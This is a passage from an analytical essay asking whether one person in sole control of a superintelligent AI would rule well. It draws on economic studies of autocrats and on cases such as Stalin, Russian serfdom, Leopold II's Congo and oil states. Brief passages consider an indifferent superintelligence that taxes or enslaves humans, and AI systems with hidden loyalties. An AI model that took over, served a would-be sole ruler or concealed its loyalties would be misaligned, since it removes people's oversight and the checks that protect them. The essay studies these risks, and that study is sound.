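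The author acknowledges that the model also assumes that the right morality is linear, so that twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good, and that powerholders can trade peacefully. It further assumes that bodhisattvas and rivals are both rare and have equal resources on average. If more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would achieve little. The powerholders must also differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, which is unlikely if they are colleagues who seized power together. The author doubts that the models give a complete picture and suspects that the best number of powerholders is higher than they suggest.

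The model favours fewer powerholders than it otherwise would if some people are "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything, because each new powerholder then brings a small risk of total loss. On the author's guesses about how rare destroyers are, adding people helps up to about ten thousand and does harm after that, so one ruler is still far below the best number. The author also thinks it rather unlikely that one person among many could do so much damage.

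Having many powerholders also helps when selfish wants are linear, the case in which the generosity argument failed earlier. Suppose everyone mainly wants their own monuments, but values each unit of some shared good, such as a flourishing galaxy, at a millionth of a unit of monuments. Nobody would give up monuments for it on their own. But if a million people agree to give up one unit each, each of them gets a million units of the shared good, which is worth as much to them as the unit they gave up. In general, if N people each value a unit of the shared good at m units of monuments, the bargain works when N is at least 1/m. A sole ruler has nobody to bargain with, so her m would have to be at least 1.

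### What generosity could and could not achieve

There is a strong case that a ruler with weak goodwill would keep people fed, housed and healthy, since doing so would take almost none of her wealth. She would only need to wish them slightly more good than ill and have no ambition that would use up everything first. Experiments and billionaires' giving both suggest that plenty of people have that much goodwill. The case that she wouldn't persecute anyone is weaker. She could be generous to nearly everyone and still hate one small group, and being rich would give her no reason to stop tormenting it.

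Weak goodwill adds little to the case for good rule. A ruler who lets people criticise her, leave her cities or raise their children in a faith she despises gives up some control, and owning another billion galaxies doesn't make her value that control any less. In the illustration, she is equally well off whether or not she attaches conditions to her gifts.

Generosity could still lead to a near-best future if the ruler gave away control of resources as well as comfort. An easygoer has no use for the distant galaxies, so she could divide them among all her subjects and have the AI protect each person's share. There would then be billions of powerholders instead of one, and in the simple version of the model the expected value would rise from 0.01 per cent to about 50 per cent. She would give up almost nothing she wants, but she would have to let other people use those galaxies in ways she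 might dislike.

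## How have countries fared under autocrats?

Autocrats are a closer comparison to the sole ruler than students dividing ten dollars or billionaires giving money away, because autocrats govern people. Economists have compared hundreds of them, mostly by how fast their countries' economies grew. Growth is a crude measure of benevolence, but it matters because poor countries struggle to keep people fed and healthy, and figures exist for many countries over a century or more.

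### Good rulers and lucky ones

Growth varies from year to year because of harvests, wars, oil prices and other things no ruler controls. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, estimated that annual growth during an autocrat's time in office has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so roughly one year in three is more than 6 points above or below that ruler's average. Suppose 600 autocrats rule for nine years each and none affects the economy. Averaging over nine years reduces the standard deviation to about 6/√9 = 2 points. About 14 of the 600 would still average at least 4 points a year above normal by luck alone, and people would probably credit them for it.

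Easterly thinks commentators also get the probabilities backwards. He sorted developing countries by average economic growth per person from 1960 to 2008, counting more than 4 per cent a year as a big success and less than -0.5 per cent as a big failure.

| | Big failure | In between | Big success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Only nine of the 89 autocracies succeeded, and all ten failures were autocracies. Autocracy can still look good for growth, because nine of the ten successes were autocracies and the successes are much better known. Easterly estimated that the *New York Times* ran about four times as many articles on a successful autocracy as on a failed one.

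Some autocrats seem to be better for economic growth than others, but the size of the difference depends a lot on which countries are in the sample. In data on 315 autocrats between 1952 and 1999, Easterly found that average growth varied from ruler to ruler with a standard deviation of 3.29 percentage points. When he replaced the real growth figures with random numbers, so that no ruler could matter, the standard deviation was still 2.94 points. In a sample limited to countries with complete records, it was 6.52 points with the real figures, compared with 3.46 with random ones.

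### When a ruler happens to die

Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is usually misleading, because a failing economy can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated and had enough growth data for 57 of the others. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

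"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth changed more than usual when an autocrat died, and that the variance of these changes was 62 per cent above normal. It found no detectable effect when a democratic leader died. It estimates that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds 2.1 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make a country twice as rich after about 33 years as it would otherwise have been. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died.

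Across all 57 deaths, however, average growth hardly changed, because it rose after some and fell after others. The effects were strongest where the autocrat had no political party or legislature to deal with. Removing constraints therefore seems to make a ruler's own judgement and character matter more, without making the average ruler any better. A sole ruler would have no constraints, so the result would presumably depend even more on the individual.

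The effects may not last, though. Easterly looked at the same deaths and found that about 65 per cent of any unusual growth in the first five years under new leadership disappeared in the next five.

### How many autocrats are good for growth?

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 661 autocrats in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Their definition of autocracy includes countries with some democratic features. For each ruler, they tested whether growth was significantly higher or lower than the average across all countries and years. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5 per cent would have significantly higher growth by chance, and about 2.5 per cent significantly lower.

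They found that 3.3 per cent of autocrats, or about 22 people, had significantly high growth, which chance could easily explain. Another 6.8 per cent, or about 45 people, had significantly low growth, which is more than chance could explain. Autocrats whose governments spent unusually large amounts on health or education were no more common than chance would predict. Those whose governments spent unusually little on education were much more common than chance would predict, though the result for health was weaker.

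Jones and Olken found good and bad surprises about equally often, while Rizio and Skali found mostly bad ones. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Jones and Olken compared autocrats who died with their successors, who were usually also autocrats, so their method can't detect harm that both do. Rizio and Skali compared autocrats with all leaders, so anything that slows growth across autocracies counts against each autocrat.

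Their test also misses most moderately good rulers. In the earlier illustration, a nine-year ruler needs growth almost 4 percentage points above average to stand out from the noise. A ruler who raised annual growth by one percentage point would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. Easterly and Pennings (2020) had the same difficulty estimating individual leaders' contributions in *Leader Value Added*. Few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and it was hard to tell which ones were good for growth.

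Rizio and Skali go further and argue that even the successful autocrats were mostly "riding the wave" of growth that had begun before they took over. They found no statistically significant change in growth when these rulers came to power, but a fall of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points when the unsuccessful ones did. This part of their argument is weak. Their estimates for the successful autocrats are increases of about 3 to 6 points a year, which would be enormous if real, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out zero. They also picked the unsuccessful rulers for having low growth, so some fall from earlier years was likely even if those rulers had no effect.

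So the spectacular successes are about as rare as we would expect from chance. Autocrats who do a modest amount of good could be much more common, but these methods would have trouble detecting them.

### Can anyone trust the figures?

Most of these studies rely on governments' own growth figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checks such figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allowed for other differences between the countries. He estimates that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported 4 per cent would really be about 3.

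The gap between reported growth and growth in light was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer checks on them. This suggests that autocracies were lying, and not just producing less light from the same growth, for example by building more factories and fewer streetlights. In a Q&A with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that autocracies tend to inflate public investment and government spending rather than figures that outsiders can check, such as trade.

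Accurate economic figures would probably make autocrats look worse in Rizio and Skali's test. They might also change some of Jones and Olken's results, because a new ruler who lies more about the economy than the last one did will seem to have improved it.

### Rule by one person, and for how long

Autocracies range from a ruling party that replaces its leader every few years to a general who gives government posts to his relatives. The second kind is *personalist*, meaning that one person or a very small group makes the decisions and no party, legislature or army can restrain them. A sole ruler in control of a superintelligent AI would be the most extreme case possible.

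*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with stronger institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

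Those averages could reflect differences between countries that have nothing to do with their rulers, so Blattman and colleagues also tracked income within each country as its system changed. The result depended on how they identified personalist rule. On two of their six measures, a move from democracy to personalist autocracy was associated with a fall in income of about 1 per cent in the first year. On the other four, they found no clear difference. The measures often classify the same ruler differently, and even Mao counts as personalist on only some of them. But whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference.

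They also looked for the reasons. Private investment was lower under personalist rule, which would hardly matter to a ruler whose AI can build everything. More children died and fewer went to school than in other autocracies. This is more worrying, since a ruler who neglects children when helping them requires a sacrifice may still not think of them once his AI could help them without one.

Evidence on whether rulers improve with time is mixed. Jones and Olken tried to test Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt by asking whether growth changed more favourably after the death of a leader who had ruled for a long time. It didn't, and the leader's age made no difference either. Other researchers disagree. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) reviews such work and cites Clague and colleagues, who expect autocrats to protect property better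 the longer they have ruled, and Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, who found that growth gets worse as autocrats age. This may be because old rulers stop caring about a future they won't see. A sole ruler who never aged might avoid that decline, but not ageing is no reason to expect him to improve.

Of the 661 autocrats in Rizio and Skali's study, 189 ruled for more than ten years. About four of these (2.1 per cent) had significantly high growth, while 5.8 per cent had significantly low growth. Long-serving autocrats did no better than the rest, even though a ruler whose country prospers should find it easier to stay in power.

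### Two rulers with good reputations

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, is the usual example of a benevolent autocrat. Easterly puts growth on the scale of Lee's success at 3 to 4 points above the world average for several decades. Over 31 years, the noise in the earlier illustration would average out to about 1.1 points, so luck alone would rarely produce such a record. Lee's government also housed most of the population in decent public flats and kept corruption low. Singapore's success may be partly due to the place, since Hong Kong also prospered, under British governors who mostly stayed only a few years.

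Lee's government locked up opponents without trial, and it held one former member of parliament, Chia Thye Poh, for 23 years. But Lee's power had limits. He had to win elections, even if they were unfair, and he led a party with other capable people in it. He also had to keep foreign investors happy, because Singapore was a small island with hardly any natural resources. Blattman and colleagues use Singapore under his party as an example of an autocracy with strong institutions. Rizio and Skali describe a theory by Besley and Kudamatsu that may explain his success: autocrats govern well when a group of insiders can remove them without losing its own position.

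Lee still deserves some credit, because many leaders who had parties and investors to please stole money anyway. Mobutu, who ruled Zaire for 32 years, built up a fortune of about $5 billion while the average income there fell by more than half. Lee's rule shows that someone can hold great power for decades and mostly use it for the public, but it is much weaker evidence of how a ruler whom nobody can remove would behave.

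Joseph II ruled the Habsburg lands in central Europe alone from 1780 to 1790. He had inherited his throne and wanted to improve his subjects' lives. He let Protestants and Orthodox Christians worship, removed many restrictions on Jews, relaxed censorship and freed serfs from their personal bondage to landlords. He also closed hundreds of monasteries and made German the language of government in Hungary, where most people didn't speak it. To save wood, he ordered his subjects to bury their dead in sacks, which were dropped into the grave through a trapdoor in a reusable parish coffin.

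The order on burials appalled people, and he withdrew it within months. The nobles and the Church resisted many of his other reforms. By the end of his reign, the Austrian Netherlands had revolted, Hungary was close to revolt, and he was at war with the Ottomans. Shortly before he died, he cancelled most of his reforms in Hungary, but kept religious toleration and the measures that helped the serfs.

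Joseph's example supports Herd's claim that an absolute ruler can mean well. An obedient superintelligence would have let him free the serfs without fighting the nobles. It would also have let him keep the reusable coffins, which he gave up because his subjects objected and he couldn't ignore them.

### Rulers who gave up power

A ruler could do a lot of good by giving power away, as the easygoer might with her distant galaxies. Real rulers seldom do this willingly. Rizio and Skali counted 1,411 periods in office, under both democrats and autocrats, and found only 21 in which the country went from autocracy to democracy. Some of those leaders were probably giving in to protests.

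The best modern example of a benevolent autocrat is Jigme Singye Wangchuck, king of Bhutan. In 1998 he handed the daily business of government to a cabinet elected by the national assembly, and gave the assembly the power to remove him. He abdicated in 2006, and Bhutan held its first general election in 2008, although many of his subjects wanted him to stay in charge. The country also grew quickly under him, though its growth figures are among the least reliable. Yet in the years around 1990, his government stripped many Nepali-speaking residents of their citizenship, and about 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. Even a ruler who willingly gives up power may therefore treat some of his people inhumanely.

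Older examples of rulers giving up power are mostly less inspiring. The Roman general Sulla gave up his dictatorship after killing thousands of his enemies. The emperor Diocletian retired after a serious illness, and Charles V, who ruled Spain and much of Europe in the sixteenth century, abdicated when he was worn out by gout. Julius Nyerere left the presidency of Tanzania in 1985, when his economic policies had plainly failed, but stayed on as head of the ruling party. Lee remained in Singapore's cabinet for 21 years after stepping down as prime minister.

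A sole ruler who never fell ill or grew old would lose two of the most common reasons for retiring. On the other hand, many dictators stay in office because they expect their successors to jail or kill them, and a sole ruler could ask the AI to protect him in retirement. But if the AI still obeyed him, he could take back power whenever he liked.

### Intentions

Economic results don't show what a ruler wanted. A dictator who owns half the country's businesses may promote growth to make himself richer, and the economy may shrink under a kind ruler who inherits a civil war. Rizio and Skali admit they can't tell benevolent autocrats from selfish ones who happened to need growth, so their count of successes includes both.

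Millemaci and colleagues tried to separate benevolence from self-interest. They reasoned that a selfish ruler might want a growing economy, but only one who cared about people would also prioritize health, education and other long-term public goods. They combined several indicators of these goods into a single score for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. If some autocrats were unusually benevolent, some autocracies should have scored exceptionally high and others very low, as they do for growth. Instead, the share of democracies that reached any given score was at least as large as the share of autocracies. The researchers conclude that fast growth under autocrats usually comes from self-interest.

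That is probably the best evidence that benevolent autocrats are uncommon, but it is indirect, because a well-meaning ruler with few trained doctors or teachers could score badly. And Singapore did rank among the highest scorers outside the rich democracies in the most recent decade.

We can learn little about repression from any of these scores. Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who crowned himself emperor of Central Africa, had schoolchildren killed for protesting against uniforms from his wife's company, and those deaths barely affect an average growth rate. The data are also unlikely to contain a clear case of good rule, since researchers classify a country as an autocracy largely because its people lack political freedom.

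Herd predicts what would happen over centuries, whereas the average autocrat in Rizio and Skali's data ruled for nine years. One of the longest tests in history is the reign of Louis XIV, who governed France himself for 54 years. He outlawed Protestant worship 24 years into that period, when he was 47 and at the height of his power. But he still had rivals abroad and was getting older.

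## Did autocrats do harm because they were insecure or needed their subjects?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that past rulers could lose their power, and often their lives with it. They also needed other people's labour and wealth, and seldom knew what was really going on. Someone in sole control of a superintelligent AI would have none of these problems. Autocrats might therefore have done harm because of fear, greed and ignorance, in which case their record tells us little about the effects of power itself.

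If Herd is right, rulers who had less to fear or wanted less from their subjects should have done less harm. Ignorance also killed millions, most notoriously in Mao's Great Leap Forward, but it can be set aside when examining fear and need.

### What rulers have to fear

Rulers who lose power by force have good reason to be afraid. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza recorded what happened to the leaders of 188 countries, from 1875 to 2004, in the year after they left office. Of the 1,893 who left according to their country's rules, 93 per cent went unpunished. Another 567 lost office irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations, and of these 43 per cent went into exile, 18 per cent went to prison and 20 per cent were killed by their opponents.

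Dictators fare worse than leaders in general. Escribà-Folch found in *Accountable for what* that losing power led to exile, prison or death for 47 per cent of dictators between 1946 and 2004. Personalist rulers were the most likely to die or flee.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because many exiles live comfortably. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) found in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* that exile generally doesn't work as a punishment. If exile is left out, the Archigos figures are 38 per cent for leaders who lost office irregularly and 2 per cent for those who left by the rules, so a leader who expects a coup still has much more to fear.

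This kind of fear can make rulers dangerous. *Which Way Out* (Goemans 2008) describes how Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, purged his inner circle in 1978 and provoked a mutiny in his army. When the surviving mutineers fled to Tanzania, he sent troops after them and started a war. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanians had fought, and concluded that Amin's men had executed them and dumped the bodies there to make them look like battle casualties. A ruler with secure power would have no mutineers to pursue, so he would not have this reason to start a war.

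A ruler's fear can also lead him to act in ways that give him more to fear. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who has jailed his critics has fewer people to stop his next mistake and more enemies who want him to lose power.

This shows that frightened rulers do harm, but Herd also requires that safe rulers do less of it. Ritter (2014) tested this in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, using data on all states from 1990 to 2004. Leaders with more secure jobs were less likely to use repression, but were more brutal when they did.

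The first result fits Herd's view, but people may also protest less against a leader they have no hope of removing, which would leave him with less to repress. The second result is a problem for Herd's view. If it held for a sole ruler, his subjects might have long quiet periods interrupted by terrible episodes, and a reign of several centuries could include many of them. However, the finding comes from presidents and generals, none of whom had secure power, so applying it to a sole ruler is a large extrapolation.

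Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge powerful colleagues when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, because that is when they can get away with it. So a ruler may do the most harm when he is safest. But Herd could reasonably reply that these dictators act quickly because their rivals may become stronger later, and that a permanently safe ruler would have no such reason to hurry.

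Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as one person gathers more of the power in a dictatorship. This seems to count against Herd, since a sole ruler would have all the power. But personalist rulers also face the worst fates if they fall, so they may repress more out of fear. The data can't easily separate the effect of having more power from the effect of having more to lose.

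### Stalin after he had won

By the end of 1929, Joseph Stalin had beaten every serious rival for the leadership of the Soviet Union. The Great Terror came seven years later. According to its own records, the secret police passed about 680,000 death sentences in 1937 and 1938. The party had elected 139 members and candidate members to its Central Committee in 1934, and Stalin had 98 of them shot.

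Most of the victims were ordinary people. An order of July 1937 gave each region a quota of former rich peasants, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements" to shoot or send to camps. The quotas totaled about 76,000 executions and 193,000 camp sentences. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, Moscow usually agreed, and the police eventually shot about 387,000 people under this order.

Historians still disagree about why Stalin carried out the Great Terror. Oleg Khlevniuk thinks he expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the invaders. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's head of government at the time, gave the same justification in old age. Sudduth's theory also fits the purge of the party, since Stalin killed his old opponents long after they had lost the means to resist him. James Harris puts more weight on bad information. The police tortured prisoners into confessing to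 imaginary plots, and he thinks the confessions helped convince Stalin that plots were everywhere. Others point to Stalin's vindictive character or his ideology.

If any of the first three explanations is right, secure power and an honest AI would have removed much of the motive. Stalin's quotas fit these explanations less well, because a quota doesn't identify anyone dangerous, and he approved the numbers before the police had chosen most of the people. He may have been so afraid that he thought it worth killing many harmless people to catch a few enemies. But he also seems to have wanted to get rid of certain kinds of people. An AI could have told him which of them were harmless, but that would have saved them only if he minded killing harmless people.

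Stalin's conduct after the Second World War is even harder to explain by real danger. By 1950 he had defeated Germany and tested an atomic bomb, and he had no visible challenger. Yet his camps and penal colonies held about 2.5 million people, more than ever before, and he was still having senior officials shot. Weeks before he died in 1953, the newspapers accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders on foreign orders.

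One explanation is that he still *felt* unsafe, however safe he was. If so, security could improve a sole ruler only if he believed he was secure, and he might well doubt it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a suspicious ruler could imagine that some engineer had hidden one in his AI. The AI could truthfully tell him that nobody had, but a disloyal AI would say the same. Someone who has just won a contest for control of the world may be especially prone to such suspicions.

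### What Russian nobles wanted from their serfs

Herd's main example of harm caused by need is Russian serfdom in its last decades. Serfs were peasants bound to a noble's estate who owed the noble labour or payments. Herd thinks most nobles were selfish and few were sadistic. They took what they could because they wanted to live well, and some of the worst treatment came from nobles who faced financial ruin. He says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.

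Historians support a good deal of this account. The nobles were short of money, and by 1859 they had mortgaged about two thirds of their serfs to state banks. Steven Hoch, in *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), studied the records of Petrovskoe, a large estate south-east of Moscow. The serfs there ate rather well for European peasants of the time. The managers also flogged about four fifths of the adult men at least once within two years, mostly for bad work or theft. Both facts make sense if the owner saw the serfs as a source of income.

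The claim that sadism was rare is harder to check. Most serfs couldn't write, and from 1767 the law forbade them to petition the monarch against their owners. Many cruel acts would have left no record for historians or AI models to learn from.

Economic need doesn't explain the case of Darya Saltykova, a Russian noblewoman whom Catherine the Great's judges found guilty in 1768 of killing 38 of her serfs. Most were women and girls who worked in her house, and she typically had them beaten because she didn't like how they had washed the floors or the linen. She was rich, and killing servants made her poorer. The authorities dismissed complaints about her for years, until two of her serfs managed to get a petition to the empress. Saltykova was clearly exceptional, but a sole ruler who didn't need his subjects could still have the same kind of motive.

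One of Herd's critics objected to excusing rulers because they stood to gain from the harm they did. The critic wrote that people have a chance nearly every day to snatch a weaker person's purse and run, and that not doing so is what makes them decent. On this view, a noble who ruined a family to pay for a better carriage showed his character. Herd answered that people with few principles can still have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough once they have nothing to gain from hurting anyone.

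Herd's answer works for the carriage, because the AI can make carriages. But the critic is right that the nobles' goodwill must have been very weak if such small gains outweighed it. A sole ruler with equally weak goodwill might hurt people for gains that have nothing to do with money, such as the pleasure of winning an argument or of removing an ugly town from his view.

Fear also did some good in Russia. Rebels under Yemelyan Pugachev had killed more than a thousand nobles in the 1770s, and the nobility remembered it. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it began to abolish itself from below. He freed the serfs five years later. He had other reasons, including Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, but a tsar with secure power could have ignored the serfs and the defeat.

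### Leopold II

Leopold II was about as safe as a ruler can be. He inherited the throne of Belgium in 1865 and kept it until he died in 1909. From 1885 he also personally owned the Congo, where he answered to no parliament. He never visited it. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber, took their wives hostage until they delivered it, and burned villages that refused. Soldiers had to account for their bullets by bringing back severed hands, and some cut them from living people. Nobody counted the population at the time, so estimates of the death toll range from about 1.5 million to 15 million.

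Herd puts this down to greed for rubber, and the timing partly supports him. Leopold had spent most of his fortune on the Congo by 1890 and needed a loan from the Belgian state to keep going. Demand for rubber tyres then rescued his finances. But the abuses became worse during the boom, when he was no longer short of money. He spent much of the profit on palaces, parks and monuments in Belgium.

So his greed did not fade as he grew richer. He resembles the ruler in the earlier illustration who wants to fill space with monuments to her family. But in the scenario, machines could build the monuments, so no one would have to cut off a villager's hand to pay for them.

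cousin_it's contrast between Belgium and the Congo gives Leopold too much credit at home. Belgium's parliament passed the laws that restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote, and the king could do almost nothing without a minister's signature. Nobody knows how he would have treated the Belgians if he had been free to do as he liked.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference by how many supporters Leopold needed in each place. His explanation comes from *selectorate theory*, which distinguishes two groups (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*). The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

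Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars to spend on staying in office. If he needs a thousand supporters, he can give each of them a million dollars and ignore everybody else. If he needs five million, he can give each of them only $200, which won't buy much loyalty, so he does better to build hospitals and schools that they can all use. Bueno de Mesquita argues in *Dateline Congo* that Leopold II needed many Belgians and therefore governed them well, while in the Congo he needed only a few people and could keep them happy at everyone else's expense. The subtitle of *Leopold II and the selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) contrasts this account with a racial explanation.

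However, racism also seems to be part of the explanation. France was a democracy, yet the companies it licensed in the neighbouring French Congo copied Leopold's rubber system, with similar results. Selectorate theory can explain this too, since the villagers couldn't vote in French elections, but it doesn't explain why French voters didn't mind. Both colonies had valuable rubber and rulers who didn't need the villagers' support or think of them as equals. A sole ruler wouldn't need his subjects' support either, and he might look down on some of them as Leopold did.

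Leopold also faced critics he could not silence. Missionaries, journalists and a British consul publicised the atrocities, and in 1905 a commission he had appointed confirmed many of them. He still kept the Congo until 1908, when the Belgian parliament took it from him after years of foreign pressure. Forced labour continued under the new government, but the worst of the rubber terror ended. A sole ruler would face no foreign government or parliament able to take anything from him.

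In his joint post with Herd (2026), cousin_it adds the example of famine in India. Famines killed many millions under British rule, including about three million in Bengal in 1943, and India has had none on that scale since independence in 1947. Better transport and farming helped, but they don't explain such a sudden change. Indian governments, unlike British ones, had to win the votes of people who might starve.

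### Living off your subjects

A ruler's need for his subjects can benefit them. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A *roving bandit* takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce much. A *stationary bandit* stays and taxes the same people every year. He needs them to keep producing, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, protects them from other bandits, and may even build roads.

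The bandit helps his subjects only when he profits from it. Suppose he takes a share *t* of everything people produce. They work less when he takes more, so they produce 100(1 - *t*). He collects 100*t*(1 - *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half. People then produce 50, and he and they get 25 each. If a road costs him 1 and raises production by 3, he collects an extra 1.5 and builds it. If a clinic costs him 1 and raises production by only 1.5, he collects an extra 0.75 and doesn't build it, even though his subjects would gain.

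This protection disappears when the ruler has machines. If people produce almost nothing he wants, building them roads or clinics costs him more than it earns, and he would earn more from their land by giving it to the machines. Herd accepts that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty. But he argues that a sole ruler would give up almost nothing by being kind, so his treatment of people would depend on his own wishes.

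Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about how much of Olson's argument survives. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that obeys nobody and cares nothing for humans. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own and produce. It can steal all the zinc at once and gain *S*, but people will produce less afterwards, so it will get only a smaller amount *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them and get *T* in every period, where *S* > *T* > *s*. If it values a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now, taxing is better when

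δ(*S* - *s*) ≥ *S* - *T*.

For example, with *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, it will tax rather than steal if δ is at least two thirds. An AI that never dies should be patient, so Thompson expects δ to be high and concludes that the AI would rule as a "rational autocrat". Even if it enslaved people, it would have reason to keep them healthy and not torture them, because torture reduces output.

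The part of the argument about patience carries over, since a human ruler who never aged might be just as patient, but most of the rest doesn't. The AI in the model spares people because it wants what they will produce. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that even if the AI is better at making zinc, it may prefer to leave the job to humans and save its computing power for harder problems. But a sole ruler can build more machines, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work will pay for their food and land. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million to 3 million by 1960.

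A human ruler would also want more than raw materials. He may be fond of people, which would protect them better than an interest in taxing them. He may also enjoy hurting them, and he would have no economic reason to stop if he didn't need the output that torture reduces. Thompson suggests that humans might pay an indifferent superintelligence to stop harming them, but a sole ruler's subjects would have little to offer him except their company and their good opinion.

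### Rulers who live on oil

Some modern rulers already get most of their income from sources other than their subjects' work, such as oil. Producing oil takes only a small, skilled workforce, often foreign, and the money goes straight to the government. The table gives approximate World Bank and UN estimates for 2010 for three oil states, with Poland for comparison.

| Country | Income per person | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Life expectancy |
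|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $15,000 | 100 | 57 |
| Kuwait | $40,000 | 11 | 78 |
| Qatar | $70,000 | 9 | 79 |
| Poland | $13,000 | 6 | 76 |

Teodoro Obiang has been president of Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa, since 1979. The country was desperately poor until oil production took off in the 1990s. It became richer per person than Poland, yet about one child in ten died before the age of five. Obiang's government hardly tried to improve health care, even allowing for the years it takes to train thousands of nurses. Human Rights Watch found that it spent no more than about 3 per cent of its budget on health and a similar share on education, while most of the budget went on construction. The US Justice Department said that Obiang's son, a minister with an official salary of less than $100,000 a year, had acquired more than $300 million in assets.

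This counts against the argument that weak goodwill is enough when generosity is cheap. Vaccinating every child in a country of about a million people would have cost very little compared with the oil money. It would still have taken some effort and honest officials, neither of which a sole ruler with an AI would need. Obiang also had reason to be afraid. He took power by overthrowing his uncle, whom he then had executed, and foreign mercenaries plotted to overthrow him in 2004. He may have spent the money on relatives and generals because they were the people who could remove him.

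Kuwait and Qatar show that rulers who don't depend on their subjects' work can still treat them well. Their citizens get free health care and education, and most employed citizens work for the government. The ruling families may feel some loyalty to their own people, who are few and easy to provide for. But they also want the citizens' support. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, though the emir suspended it in 2024. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,500 and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Qatar raised the pay of its public employees by 60 per cent later that year.

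Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population, and many do the building and cleaning. For decades they couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission, and many employers kept their passports and paid them late or not at all. So Qatar treated the foreign workers it needed much worse than the citizens whose labour it could do without. That supports Herd by suggesting that needing someone's work can lead to exploitation. It also shows how sharply a generous government can distinguish between those it counts as its own people and everyone else. Qatar began to dismantle the permission rule only after years of foreign criticism in the run-up to the 2022 football World Cup.

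### A ruler with nothing to fear and nothing to gain

Secure power would remove some of the main causes of past cruelty. A sole ruler would not need to starve a village for its rubber, flog a serf for working slowly or start a war to get rid of mutineers. A great deal of the harm autocrats have done was of this sort. If most of it was, their average record makes a sole ruler look worse than he would probably be.

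Removing a ruler's insecurity and need for subjects would leave other causes of harm in place. Saltykova did not beat her maids to death for money, and fear alone doesn't easily explain Stalin's quotas. Leopold's indifference to people he never met would also remain, though with machines to do the work it might lead to neglect instead of forced labour. We can't tell from history how common such motives are among rulers, because most also had practical reasons for cruelty, and the records seldom show which mattered more. Cruelty for its own sake also used to lose rulers workers and make them enemies, but neither would matter to a sole ruler who controlled a superintelligent AI.

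The scenario would also remove most of what has protected people from bad rulers. Olson's bandit feeds his subjects because he lives off them. Alexander II freed the serfs partly because he feared a revolt, and Leopold lost the Congo because other people could take it from him. None of these pressures would work on a sole ruler. Good rule would suffer most from their absence, because people have usually won their freedom from rulers who needed or feared them.

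The death of a ruler who controlled a superintelligent AI would not bring the relief that Stalin's did. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners and had released the doctors accused of plotting to kill Soviet leaders.

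## Does holding power change how people treat others?

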